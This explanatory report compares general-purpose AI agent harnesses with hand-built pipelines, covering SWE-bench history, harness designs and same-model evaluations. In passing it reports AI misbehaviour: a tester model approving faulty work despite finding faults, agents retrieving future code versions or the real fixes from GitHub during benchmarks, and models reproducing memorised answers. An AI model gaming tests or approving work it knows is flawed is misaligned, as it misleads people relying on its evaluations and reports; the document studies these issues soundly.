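# General-purpose agent harnesses and the decline of task-specific AI pipelines

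## What is a harness, and what is the argument about it?

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness. The harness is the program around the model. It sends the model text, gives it tools, carries out the actions the model requests, manages how much of the history the model sees, and ends the run. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which write and repair software from a command line, are harnesses. For years, the best automatic systems for hard technical tasks, such as finding security flaws in large programs, relied on harnesses that specialists had built for each task. More recent models often do comparable work in a harness that nobody adapted to the task. How widely this holds is an empirical question. The answer matters for safety because building a powerful AI system, including a dangerous one, used to require a team of expert engineers.

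### The model and the program around it

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, it has no memory between calls and no loop; it answers one prompt and stops. Someone who asks a bare model why a program crashes may get an excellent guess and corrected code. But the model cannot open a source file that isn't in the prompt, or run the corrected program to check whether the crash is gone. It can write a request to run a command, which another program must then carry out.

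The harness is that other program, and definitions of it differ mainly in emphasis. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) says it determines what the model sees, which tools the model may call, where state is stored, when checks run, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the harness a single job, which is to show the model everything useful for the task at every step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This simpler definition makes sense because a model works only from its context window, the limited amount of text it can handle in one call.

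Many sources call a harness a "scaffold". The word "harness" also has an older use in software testing, and an "evaluation harness" is a program that scores an agent after it has finished. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, separates these senses and sets four conditions for an agent harness: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; tools that can change something outside the model; active selection of what enters the context; and at least one control that works regardless of what the model does. A fixed sequence of steps doesn't meet these conditions, because nothing the model observes can change the sequence. Hugging Face records a broader usage in which the harness is everything except the model. This usage suits a comparison of hand-built systems with general agents, because a fixed sequence is also a program around a model and contains the human engineering.

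### One pass through the loop

The loop can be very short. *mini-swe-agent*, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind the software benchmark SWE-bench, has a core of about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is bash, the ordinary command line of Linux and similar systems. Gulati traces what those lines do in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*.

The program starts a list of messages. The first message gives the rules, mainly that every reply must contain some reasoning and exactly one command, and the second gives the task. The program then checks that the run is still within its limits on cost and steps, sends the whole list to the model, and extracts the command from the reply. If the reply breaks the format, the program adds an error message to the list and calls the model again. Otherwise it runs the command in a fresh shell, adds the output to the list, and repeats the process. The run ends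 when the model issues a command that prints an agreed completion marker, or when the run reaches either limit.

Gulati's sample task was to test the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers, and to find the starting number up to one million that gives the longest sequence. The model's first command listed the files in the directory, and its second searched them for existing Collatz code and found none. Its third wrote and ran a script that gave the answer (837,799, with a sequence of 525 numbers), and its fourth printed the completion marker. The program ran these commands and kept the history. The model had access to a record of its first command during the second call only because the program sent the entire history again.

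Larger harnesses build on this core. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's Codex, where the model either requests a tool or produces a final message, and every tool result goes into the next prompt. Since an agent can make hundreds of tool calls, the history can outgrow the context window. mini-swe-agent only appends to its history, but Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length, a step known as compaction.

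### One crash, two repairs

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines automated repair of software flaws, such as a Java library crashing whenever it opens a certain malformed file. Its 19 test cases came from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA for cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair software flaws without human help. Each system received the source code, an input that triggers the crash, a container that reliably reproduces it, the project's functional tests, and the recent code change that introduced the flaw. A repair counted if the crash disappeared and the tests still passed.

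The first way to use a model here is a fixed workflow. An analysis program with no model in it reads the stack trace (the functions active when the program crashed) and extracts the code of the suspect functions. A second program pastes the trace, the recent change and the suspect functions into a template. The template contains instructions to fix only the vulnerability, change as few lines as possible, and return the complete text of each corrected function in a set format. The workflow discards any reply that doesn't follow the format. Otherwise, it puts the new functions into a protected copy of the project, compiles it, replays the crashing input and runs the tests. After a failure, it adds the failed patch and the error logs to the prompt and repeats the sequence until a patch passes or time runs out.

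In this design the model only writes replacement functions, which makes the process cheap and easy to debug. But a mistake in the engineer's plan can make the repair fail. Xu and colleagues point out that the cause of a bug may be a global variable or other shared state outside the functions in the stack trace. The prompt then lacks the faulty code, and the model cannot search for it.

The second way is to give the same material to a general coding agent with a shell; Xu and colleagues used Claude Code. The agent decides where to look, without a template. It might run the crashing input, read the trace, open the function at the top, notice that the bad value came from elsewhere, and search for the place that set it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* advises users that they need not specify which files to read or which commands to run. The tool logs in the patching study show that the route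 varied widely. For one flaw, the agent ran four shell commands, read four files and made one edit. For another, it ran 29 shell commands, some of which may have been its own scripts for searching the code, before making an equally small edit. When a test failed, the agent used the result to continue its work rather than starting over.

The table marks who settles each decision.

| Decision | Fixed workflow | General coding agent |
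|---|---|---|
| Which code to examine | Engineer, in advance: the functions that the analysis program selects | Model, during the run |
| What goes into the prompt | Engineer: a template with set slots | Mostly the model, through what it opens; the harness compresses old material |
| What form the fix takes | Engineer: whole replacement functions | Model: any edit the tools allow |
| When to test | Engineer: after every candidate patch | Model |
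| What to do after a failure | Engineer: repeat the sequence with the logs added | Model: anything from a small correction to a new theory of the cause |
| When to stop | Engineer: on a passing patch or a timeout | Model, within the limits of the harness |
| What counts as repaired | Contest organisers | Contest organisers |

Anthropic's staff also made choices for the general agent, including its tools, permission checks and compaction method, but they made them for programming in general. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* drew the same distinction between the two designs in 2024. It separated workflows, which send models and tools along "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process. The fixed workflow still has one clear advantage, which is that it cannot submit an untested patch, whereas Claude Code has no built-in rule that forces it to run every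 check before it reports success.

### From bare model to specialised harness

Systems range from a bare model to a specialised harness. A **general harness** is one that wasn't built for a single field. It is usually a coding agent, because a program that can use a shell can do most things a computer can do. A **plain agent** is a general harness with its default settings and no instructions about the field. Users can then configure the harness. Claude Code, for example, reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, loads "skills" (packaged know-how for a kind of task) when they become relevant, and connects to outside tools. A **specialised harness** has stages, tools or prompts that people engineered for one kind of task, and it is a pipeline if its stages run in a fixed order.

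These categories lie on a continuum. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they were hard to sort into types. Agentless runs ten scripts in a fixed order with no feedback between them. Aider gives the model no tools and leaves the user to choose the files. The model picks the next action in nine of the 13 agents, and 11 of the 13 combine several kinds of loop.

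Configuration complicates this further. Rombaut counts it as configuration when a line in CLAUDE.md tells the agent to run the tests before committing its work, and as architecture when a loop in the harness runs the tests itself. Both carry the same human know-how, and the practical difference is that a model can overlook the line but cannot skip the loop.

Even a minimal harness can come with some task-specific guidance. The task prompt in Gulati's log includes a recommended six-step routine for fixing bugs, from finding the relevant files and reproducing the problem to testing edge cases. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Code a CLAUDE.md file along with the crash data, so strictly speaking they tested a configured harness, not a plain agent. How much that matters depends on how much security advice the file contained. To judge a claim that "an off-the-shelf agent" matched a specialised system,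 readers need to know what instructions and files the agent was given.

According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a general harness is cheaper and reusable but may offer little help with a task's particular bottleneck. A specialised harness can reach higher peak performance but may overfit to one benchmark. The survey recommends a design that falls between the two, with a general base and adapters for each field.

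### The argument in four steps

The claim that general harnesses have safety consequences runs as follows.

1. Specialised AI systems owed much of their success to the people who engineered them.
2. Current models in general harnesses match those systems.
3. So users no longer need to supply that engineering themselves.
4. So lack of expertise no longer limits who can build dangerous systems.

Few people in the field would dispute the first step. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent for SWE-bench, for example, they spent more time on its tools than on its overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved to another directory, so they changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped. A specialised harness of that period contained many such repairs, each of which began when someone watched the model fail and worked out why.

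Step 2 is an empirical claim that may be true for some kinds of task and not others. The cleanest test is a same-model comparison, which changes the harness and keeps the model. Xu and colleagues ran one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Claude Code repaired 16 of the 19 flaws and the best specialised design repaired 13. The developers of *mini-swe-agent* similarly report that in 2024 they put great effort into special tools and interfaces for an earlier agent, and a year later found that better models didn't need much of it.

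Such tests are easy to overinterpret. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared seven models in three harnesses and found that no harness led consistently, and that a harness that raised one model's score could lower another's. It also calls for running the same model in the same harness a second time to see how much the score changes on its own, a control that most claims about harnesses lack. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. This indicates that the choice of harness hardly mattered for those models, but all three harnesses were general ones, so the result doesn't show how a system with years of specialist work in it would have done.

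Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, because the engineering may have moved into the harness instead of disappearing. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a finding that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, most of them changes to prompts, tools and context management, so a user who downloads a general harness also gets a good deal of other people's expertise. Step 3 could still hold if that expertise is enough. The more serious difficulty is that somebody had already found the input that triggers the Java crash, built the container and written the tests. A user who starts with only the name of a program has to produce all of this or get the agent to produce it. Support for step 3 would therefore have to come from what people without the relevant training achieve with these tools on problems that no expert has prepared.

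Step 4 needs still more support, because expertise is only one limit among several, along with access to a capable model, the safeguards on that model and the money to run it for long enough. Expertise is also needed to judge results, as well as to build harnesses. In the patching tests, an automatic check could show within minutes whether a repair had worked. Where a dangerous project has no such check, somebody has to recognise a wrong result when the agent reports success, and a better harness does not by itself give a novice that ability.

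## Why would a better model need less engineering around it?

Many parts of a harness were added to fix a particular failure in an earlier model. Once a later model no longer fails in that way, the part is unnecessary and may even make the model perform worse. This would explain how a plain agent could catch up with a specialised system. But some parts of a harness do jobs that no model can do for itself, so a plain agent would probably still fall short where those parts are needed.

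### The bitter lesson

The general idea is older than today's language models. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, researchers make quick gains by building what they know about a problem into a system, but progress then levels off and a cruder method with more computation overtakes the system. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same pattern repeated in Go about 20 years later.

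A bug-fixing pipeline fits this pattern because its stages follow an engineer's theory of how to fix bugs. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic applied the lesson to harnesses, saying that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own" and that such assumptions go out of date. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, found that the frameworks its teams had built into its products to guide earlier models were obstructing newer ones.

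The analogy is imperfect. Sutton favours learning and search, and some of the most elaborate harnesses are search programs. Among the 13 coding agents that Rombaut examined, Moatless Tools explores a tree of possible edits with the same algorithm that the Go program AlphaGo used. Sutton's lesson is an argument against hand-written knowledge of the task, and a large harness may contain little of it. He also grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so a developer can't use the lesson to judge whether a particular part is obsolete this year. To find that out, the developer has to test the harness without the part.

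### What each part made up for

A large program does not fit into the context window, so someone or something must choose which files the model reads. Several of the harnesses in Rombaut's study make that choice for the model. Aider ranks files by the references between pieces of code, using PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Prometheus builds a graph database of the program's structure. Agentless narrows the search from files to classes to lines over successive model calls. But eight of the 13 harnesses give the model ordinary text-search commands such as grep and let it choose what to search for.

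Heule and Katz describe the same shift in the coding tool Cursor in *Continually improving our agent harness*. In late 2024, models were much worse at choosing their own context, so Cursor began each session by loading the folder layout and snippets of code that seemed to match the request. Most of that is gone, and the model now fetches what it needs. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) still lists semantic search, which finds code by meaning rather than exact wording, among the model's tools, but the model now decides when to use it.

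Harnesses added special editing tools because models were unreliable at referring to line numbers and writing patches in the standard format. Five of Rombaut's 13 agents settled on a tool that replaces one exact string with another. Aider has 13 edit formats and picks one to suit the model. AutoCodeRover uses an extra model call to turn the first model's plain-English choice of tool into structured data, with up to five retries. Cursor's early harness reported type errors after every edit and returned extra lines when the model asked to read too few. A model that writes correct commands and notices its own errors needs little of this. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved what was then the best score on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in late 2024 with only a shell and a text editor.

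Editing tools have nonetheless survived, partly because a better model will make fewer ambiguous requests but still depends on the harness for an accurate report of what happened. Suppose the text that a model wants to replace occurs three times in a file. The harness receives only the text, so it can't determine which occurrence to replace. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) built a harness that rejects such an edit and explains why. After a successful edit, it lists the lines that changed.

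Models also lost coherence on long tasks as the context window filled up, so harness builders divided the work in advance. The engineer at Anthropic recorded what happened to these divisions in a harness for building whole applications as one model replaced another.

| Part of the harness | For Sonnet 4.5 | For Opus 4.5 | For Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts with a fresh context and handover notes | Essential | Removed | Absent |
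| Work on one feature at a time | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Planner that turns a short prompt into a full specification | None; the user wrote the specification | Added | Kept |
| Separate agent that tests the result | None | After every feature | At the end of the build |

The restarts addressed what developers call context anxiety, Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Opus 4.5 largely lost this tendency, and Opus 4.6 could build for over two hours without anyone splitting the job into features. The engineer kept the planner because the model attempted a less ambitious application without it. The engineer had first tried to simplify by cutting many parts at once, but performance fell and it was unclear which part had mattered, so the later changes were made one at a time. These findings rest on one person's judgement of a small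 number of applications. Still, the engineer added two new parts as well as removing two as the models improved.

Stored memory has become simpler. Anthropic now lets the model summarise its own history or keep notes in a folder, although developers often assumed that a long-running agent needed a retrieval system. This only works if the model can pick out what is worth keeping. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much summarising the harness allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up. Better searching could explain those gains as much as better memory. The notes that models kept while playing Pokémon are more direct evidence. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town, and two of its 31 files held almost the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of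 steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten files sorted into folders, including one that listed lessons from its own failures.

Whether role-playing sub-agents are still useful is less settled. Some harnesses imitated a company, with a "researcher", a "coder" and a "writer" under a manager. The blog Noa on AI reports that Manus, a general agent product, dropped both the roles and the managers, and that its developer credited the largest gains to removals of this kind. The separate context window seems to have lasted, because it keeps the clutter of a subtask away from the main job. Rombaut found that in Codex CLI the model decides when to start a sub-agent and what to give it. With the freedom to do this, Opus 4.6 beat its best single-agent result on BrowseComp by only 2.8%. Heule and Katz expect specialised agents to return, with the harness coordinating one for planning, another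 for quick edits and a third for debugging.

Retry stages made up for unreliable single attempts. By default, Agentless writes 20 candidate patches and takes a majority vote, and no candidate benefits from another's failure. Aider's harness runs the tests after an edit and sends any errors back to the model. Rombaut's study includes nine agents in which the model picks the next action. Six of them now make a single attempt and rely on the model to correct course based on what it observes.

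Reflection has proved harder to hand over to the model. When the engineer at Anthropic set Claude to test finished applications, it found real faults but then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. The engineer needed several rounds of prompt changes to make it strict enough. With Opus 4.6, this tester became a waste of money on tasks that the model already did reliably, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music program, for example, it caught a record button that switched on and off but recorded nothing.

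### How training moves a skill into the model

Developers teach these skills largely through reinforcement learning. The training system puts the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer with a shell and a project's files, and gives it a task. The model makes several separate attempts, each a series of searches, edits and commands. A grader scores the results, often by running tests, and the system adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in the better attempts more likely.

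In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a patch a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise, then compared each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If four attempts out of ten pass, the average is 0.4, so each success counts as 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 and each failure as 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang and colleagues therefore set aside problems that the model had failed 16 times out of 16, and brought them back once it had improved.

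Nobody has to label the individual steps. If attempts that include a good search or a test run succeed more often, training strengthens those habits along with everything else in the successful attempts. Cursor's *Composer*, an account of the company's first agent model, reports that the model learned during this training to run complex searches, fix errors flagged by code checkers, and write and run tests. Cursor's harness of late 2024 sent the model type errors and code-checker warnings after every edit. The newer model learned to fix such errors without a rule requiring it.

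Composer 2 is an even more direct example, because Cursor compared two ways of summarizing the context when it filled up. In one, the harness used a separate prompt to ask for a summary. In the other, the model wrote summaries during training as part of each attempt, so the final reward applied to them too. Summaries that lost a vital detail tended to lead to failure, and training made such summaries less likely. The trained version consistently produced fewer errors than the prompted one and used far fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Training therefore moved part of the harness's work into the model, although the harness still has to call for the summary and carry it forward.

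Long tasks are hard to train on because an agent may take a hundred steps, and a single score at the end gives little information about which steps mattered. Yang and colleagues note that training often becomes unstable beyond a few dozen steps, and that a model without preparation may repeat the same action endlessly. To address this, they first trained a model on the separate stages of a fixed workflow, including finding the relevant file, repairing the code and writing a test that reproduces the bug. They then trained it on 5,000 publicly available agent runs and let it work without the workflow. The model kept the skills it had learned from the workflow, solving 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, against 48.0% in the fixed workflow with one patch and one test.

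The same study also shows that a pipeline can still improve results. The workflow's score rose to 60.4% with 40 patches and 40 tests for each problem and a rule for choosing among them. That gain came from extra computation and running code, the kind of method Sutton argues for.

### Why a coding agent can do other work

To work as a general agent, a coding agent needs skills that apply beyond code. Much office work takes place in databases, spreadsheets and browsers, and a program can access a large part of it. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) contrasts coding agents with a simple banking agent, whose developer must define in advance each action it can take, such as reading a balance or transferring money. A coding agent can write a tool it lacks, and when it meets an unfamiliar system, it can query the system, install a missing package, read the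 error message and try again.

Code also lets the model control what it reads. In the ordinary loop, the harness puts the full result of every tool call into the context window, so a model that needs one column of a large table must read the whole table. A model with a shell can write a script that extracts the column and prints only that. Anthropic tested this on BrowseComp, which is not a coding benchmark, in a different set-up from the memory test. Opus 4.6 scored 61.6% when it could filter its tool results, up from 45.3% when it couldn't.

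But access to a system does not teach an agent about the work people do in it. Ivanov and colleagues told an agent to order only from American vendors, and it chose companies with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names instead of using the database's country field. The script ran without an error. They suggest that training is partly to blame, because faulty code produces an immediate signal and a bad business decision usually doesn't, so a model learns to treat the job as done once the code runs. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the way rewards work, since training can only strengthen what the grader measures.

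### Where the engineering went

Reinforcement learning in a sandbox takes a lot of expert work. Cursor ran hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once to train its first Composer model. For Composer 2, its staff chose the mix of tasks and designed rewards for coding style and communication. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Staff watched for such problems and added more rewards as they appeared, much as engineers would once have added rules to the harness.

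Specialised training complicates the appeal to the bitter lesson. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interviewer asked Federico Cassano of Cursor whether a specialised coding model went against the lesson. He thought not, but pointed out that the large laboratories also train heavily on code, so their models' coding skill is partly a result of specialisation. The learning method is general, but people still decided what the model should learn and built the environments it trained in.

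Training also makes a model work better with particular tools. According to Heule and Katz, OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to use string replacement. Either company's models can use the other format, but they use more reasoning tokens and make more mistakes. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained on, and when its engineers receive a new model before launch, they spend weeks adapting the harness to it.

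Gupta and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to build one simple harness for seven families of models. The harness matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 cases, which is strong support for general harnesses, but it needed small adjustments for each family. Claude models did better when the prompt set a target such as 50 or more tool calls, while Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached it. Grok 4.20 also needed separate tools for viewing and editing files, and did better without line numbers. For this reason, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that any description of a harness record the version and settings of the model used with it.

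A developer's own harness is not always the best one for its model, though. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) points out that Opus 4.6 scored far lower in Claude Code than in some other harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Trivedy's company, LangChain, moved its coding agent from the top 30 to the top five on the same benchmark by changing only the harness. Trivedy sells tools for building harnesses, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the result still counts against the idea that joint training leaves nothing for outsiders to improve.

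So the engineering has partly moved to the laboratory rather than become unnecessary. This may hardly matter to a user whose task resembles what the laboratory trained the model to do. An engineer who finds bugs in ordinary software benefits from all those sandboxes without having to understand them, but someone with an unusual task benefits much less. A practitioner interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness* tells clients that, as a rule of thumb, the closer a task is to the model's training, the better an off-the-shelf harness will do.

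## What do software engineering benchmarks show?

Fixing bugs in open-source Python projects is about as close as a task gets to what coding models are trained on, so a general harness should do well at it. It also has the longest public record of scores, mostly from a benchmark called SWE-bench. In 2024 the leading open-source entries relied on special tools or a fixed series of stages. By 2026 models were solving nearly all of the best-known SWE-bench tasks with only a shell. Models clearly improved a great deal in between, but it is harder to tell from these scores whether specialist harnesses stopped being useful, because most of the studies compare one general harness with another.

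### How SWE-bench works

Each task begins with a bug report or feature request that someone filed on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, and that the project's developers later resolved. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to resolve it by changing the code. In one task, from the Python algebra library SymPy, a user had reported that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic missed a solution. The function failed to return 0 when asked for numbers whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17.

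Two sets of tests determine whether an agent's fix succeeds, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, to check whether the fix broke other parts of the program. The agent has to pass both sets without seeing them.

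The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Lite is a selection of 300 that is cheaper to run. SWE-bench Verified, the version that AI companies usually quoted, has 500. To produce it in 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers to a task, and threw out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

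### From special tools to a bare shell

In early 2024, the best published system solved 3.8% of the full benchmark. It retrieved files that looked relevant and asked the model to write a patch in one step. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that a model needs software designed for it, much as programmers work better in a good code editor than in a bare command line. They watched an agent fail on practice tasks and designed an interface based on what they saw.

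SWE-agent's file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers. Its search command returned at most 50 results. If a search found more, the command instead returned a message asking for a narrower search. Its edit command checked syntax and rejected changes that introduced errors. The harness kept only the last five outputs in full and shortened each older one to a single line.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the full benchmark. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues also tested the same model with an ordinary Linux shell. On the 300 Lite tasks, SWE-agent solved 54 and the shell agent solved 33, a gap of 7 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the gap as 10.7 points, which matches a comparison with a weaker shell agent that had no worked example in its prompt and solved only 22 tasks. Adding the example helped the shell agent solve 11 more tasks, about half the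 further gain of 21 from using SWE-agent's interface.

Some of the special tools lowered the agent's score. One version of the search tool showed results one at a time, as many editors do for people. The agent kept requesting the next result until it had looked at every match, and it scored 12%, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool. In 2024, harness builders had to discover such problems by trial and error.

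*Agentless* (2024), by contrast, didn't let the model choose its actions. Its pipeline always located the faulty code, then wrote candidate patches, then validated them. The reasoning was that models of the time weren't good enough to justify a complex agent. It solved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks (32%) at a cost of $0.70, beating every open-source agent then available. OpenAI adopted it to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1. Its score was 14 points higher than SWE-agent's published score, but the two results came from different models, so the gap doesn't show how much the pipeline itself contributed.

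In July 2025 the team behind SWE-agent released mini-SWE-agent, which dropped nearly all of this. One of its developers, posting on the programmers' forum Hacker News as lieret, recalled that the old machinery had been there because early models would rerun a failed command unchanged, assume that a command with no output had never run, or get the spacing wrong in their edits. The new agent, the 100-line, shell-only loop described earlier, solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4. For comparison, lieret cited 70% for Anthropic's own unpublished harness.

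Anthropic's harness was nearly as simple as the other one in this comparison, which people often cite as a tie between a trivial harness and a sophisticated one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), it gave the model a shell and a tool that edits files by replacing strings, and Anthropic had just removed a third tool, used for planning. The announcement also reports a score of 72.7% for Sonnet 4, not 70%, so the gap was about 8 points, not 5. The editing tool, a different prompt and ordinary variation between runs could all have contributed to the gap.

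The better comparison is with 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo with a shell solved 11% of SWE-bench Lite. Sonnet 4 with a shell later solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified. The two sets of tasks differ, but not by enough to explain such a large increase, and the harness had hardly grown, so most of the improvement must have come from the model.

Anthropic published a partial answer to what a more elaborate harness would have added to Sonnet 4. In its "high compute" set-up, the model makes several attempts in parallel, the harness discards any patch that breaks the project's existing tests, and a scoring model picks the best of the rest. With this set-up, Sonnet 4's score rose from 72.7% to 80.2%. Anthropic compares the discarding step to the one in Agentless, so one stage of the 2024 pipeline was still useful a year later. However, that stage requires little knowledge of software repair, and anyone with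 a set of tests could apply it.

The SWE-bench organisers now use mini-SWE-agent to compare models, and the Verified leaderboard shows the agent's results by default. They say they don't tune it for higher scores, but they warn that results from its first and second major versions may not be comparable, because the second changed how the model issues commands.

### Why a high score on SWE-bench Verified now means little

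By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all using mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI, which tests models independently, no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are already near the maximum.

Those scores are also higher than they should be. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. One of these is the SymPy task, where the developers had fixed three bug reports at once. The hidden tests cover all three, but the agent sees only the report about the missing root, so an agent that fixes exactly what the report describes will fail. In another task, the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions.

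If nobody could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Opus 5 scored 97%, or 485 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. A good guess may be enough for some of them, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a much lower estimate of the benchmark's error rate, 5 to 10%. But a model trained on the answers can pass more easily. The projects and their fixes are public, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of at least some tasks. On a task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in a later version.

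Agents have also found answers during the test. In September 2025 lieret confirmed that the benchmark's containers gave agents access to later versions of the code, and that recent models had begun to use them in a small share of tasks. The organisers have since fixed this. Internet access is a bigger problem. *What Does a Harness Buy?* first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access, and the agents fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The study discarded those runs and cut off web access.

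These problems also make harnesses harder to compare. If a model has memorized the fix, it doesn't need good search tools or careful context management to find it, so any two harnesses will score about the same. Scores near 100% also leave little room for the better harness to score higher. A tie on SWE-bench Verified in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that two harnesses are equally good than a tie in 2024 would have been.

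### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, published a comparison in February 2026 that doesn't depend on SWE-bench. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It normally uses its own harnesses. Sceptics had objected that this underestimated the models, because so much work had gone into Claude Code and Codex that they would surely do better.

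One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, is the basic agent loop with little added. In the other, Triframe, one sub-agent advises on strategy before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the top-rated action. Codex is close to ReAct with a better file editor, while Claude Code is a loop that can start sub-agents. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses, and their makers optimised them for their own models. METR ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex.

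METR used bootstrap samples to check whether a difference between harnesses could be due to its choice of tasks. A bootstrap sample is a new data set of the same size, drawn at random from the original results with replacement. If the original tasks were A, B, C, D and E, one sample might be A, A, C, D and E. The analyst calculates both harnesses' time horizons on each sample and notes which harness has the longer one. If the same harness wins in nearly every sample, the result doesn't depend on a few tasks that happened to favor it.

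Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards METR's harness but falls well short of the usual standard, where one side must win in about 97.5% of samples. These percentages are not task success rates, and they don't show that the harnesses are equal, because noisy data can obscure a real difference. METR concludes only that Claude Code and Codex don't make a huge difference to the time horizons of the two models tested. Its earlier trials with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had suggested the same.

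METR lists several reasons for caution. The products might need more tokens than its own harnesses do. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising near the limit of 8 million tokens, but when METR repeated the run with 32 million, the time horizon barely changed. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, might benefit much more from Codex than plain GPT-5 does, although METR doubts that it would double the time horizon. The code connecting the two products to METR's tests was also rough, and METR thinks that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could moderately improve their results.

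The products also normally work with a person who checks in and answers questions, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex would finish a run by offering to do more "if you want". Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its to-do list after the plan had turned out badly. In a task that allowed only a few queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that didn't print the answers.

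The comparison slightly favours METR's two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, because each product was compared with the harness that worked better for its model. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

Vals AI's scores include a few same-model comparisons, and the commercial products didn't score higher in those either. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, against 76.4% in Codex and 76.2% in Factory, another commercial agent. Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. But Codex and Claude Code cost less than half as much per task as mini-SWE-agent and finished in about a quarter of the time. They may have stopped sooner, which a paying customer might prefer.

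### Where the harness still changes the result

Other studies have found large differences between harnesses that ran the same model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites one with a spread of 27.4 points across five harnesses, and another with 23.8 points across six. Some of this comes from how the harnesses were connected to the benchmark rather than how good they are. In the five-harness study, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

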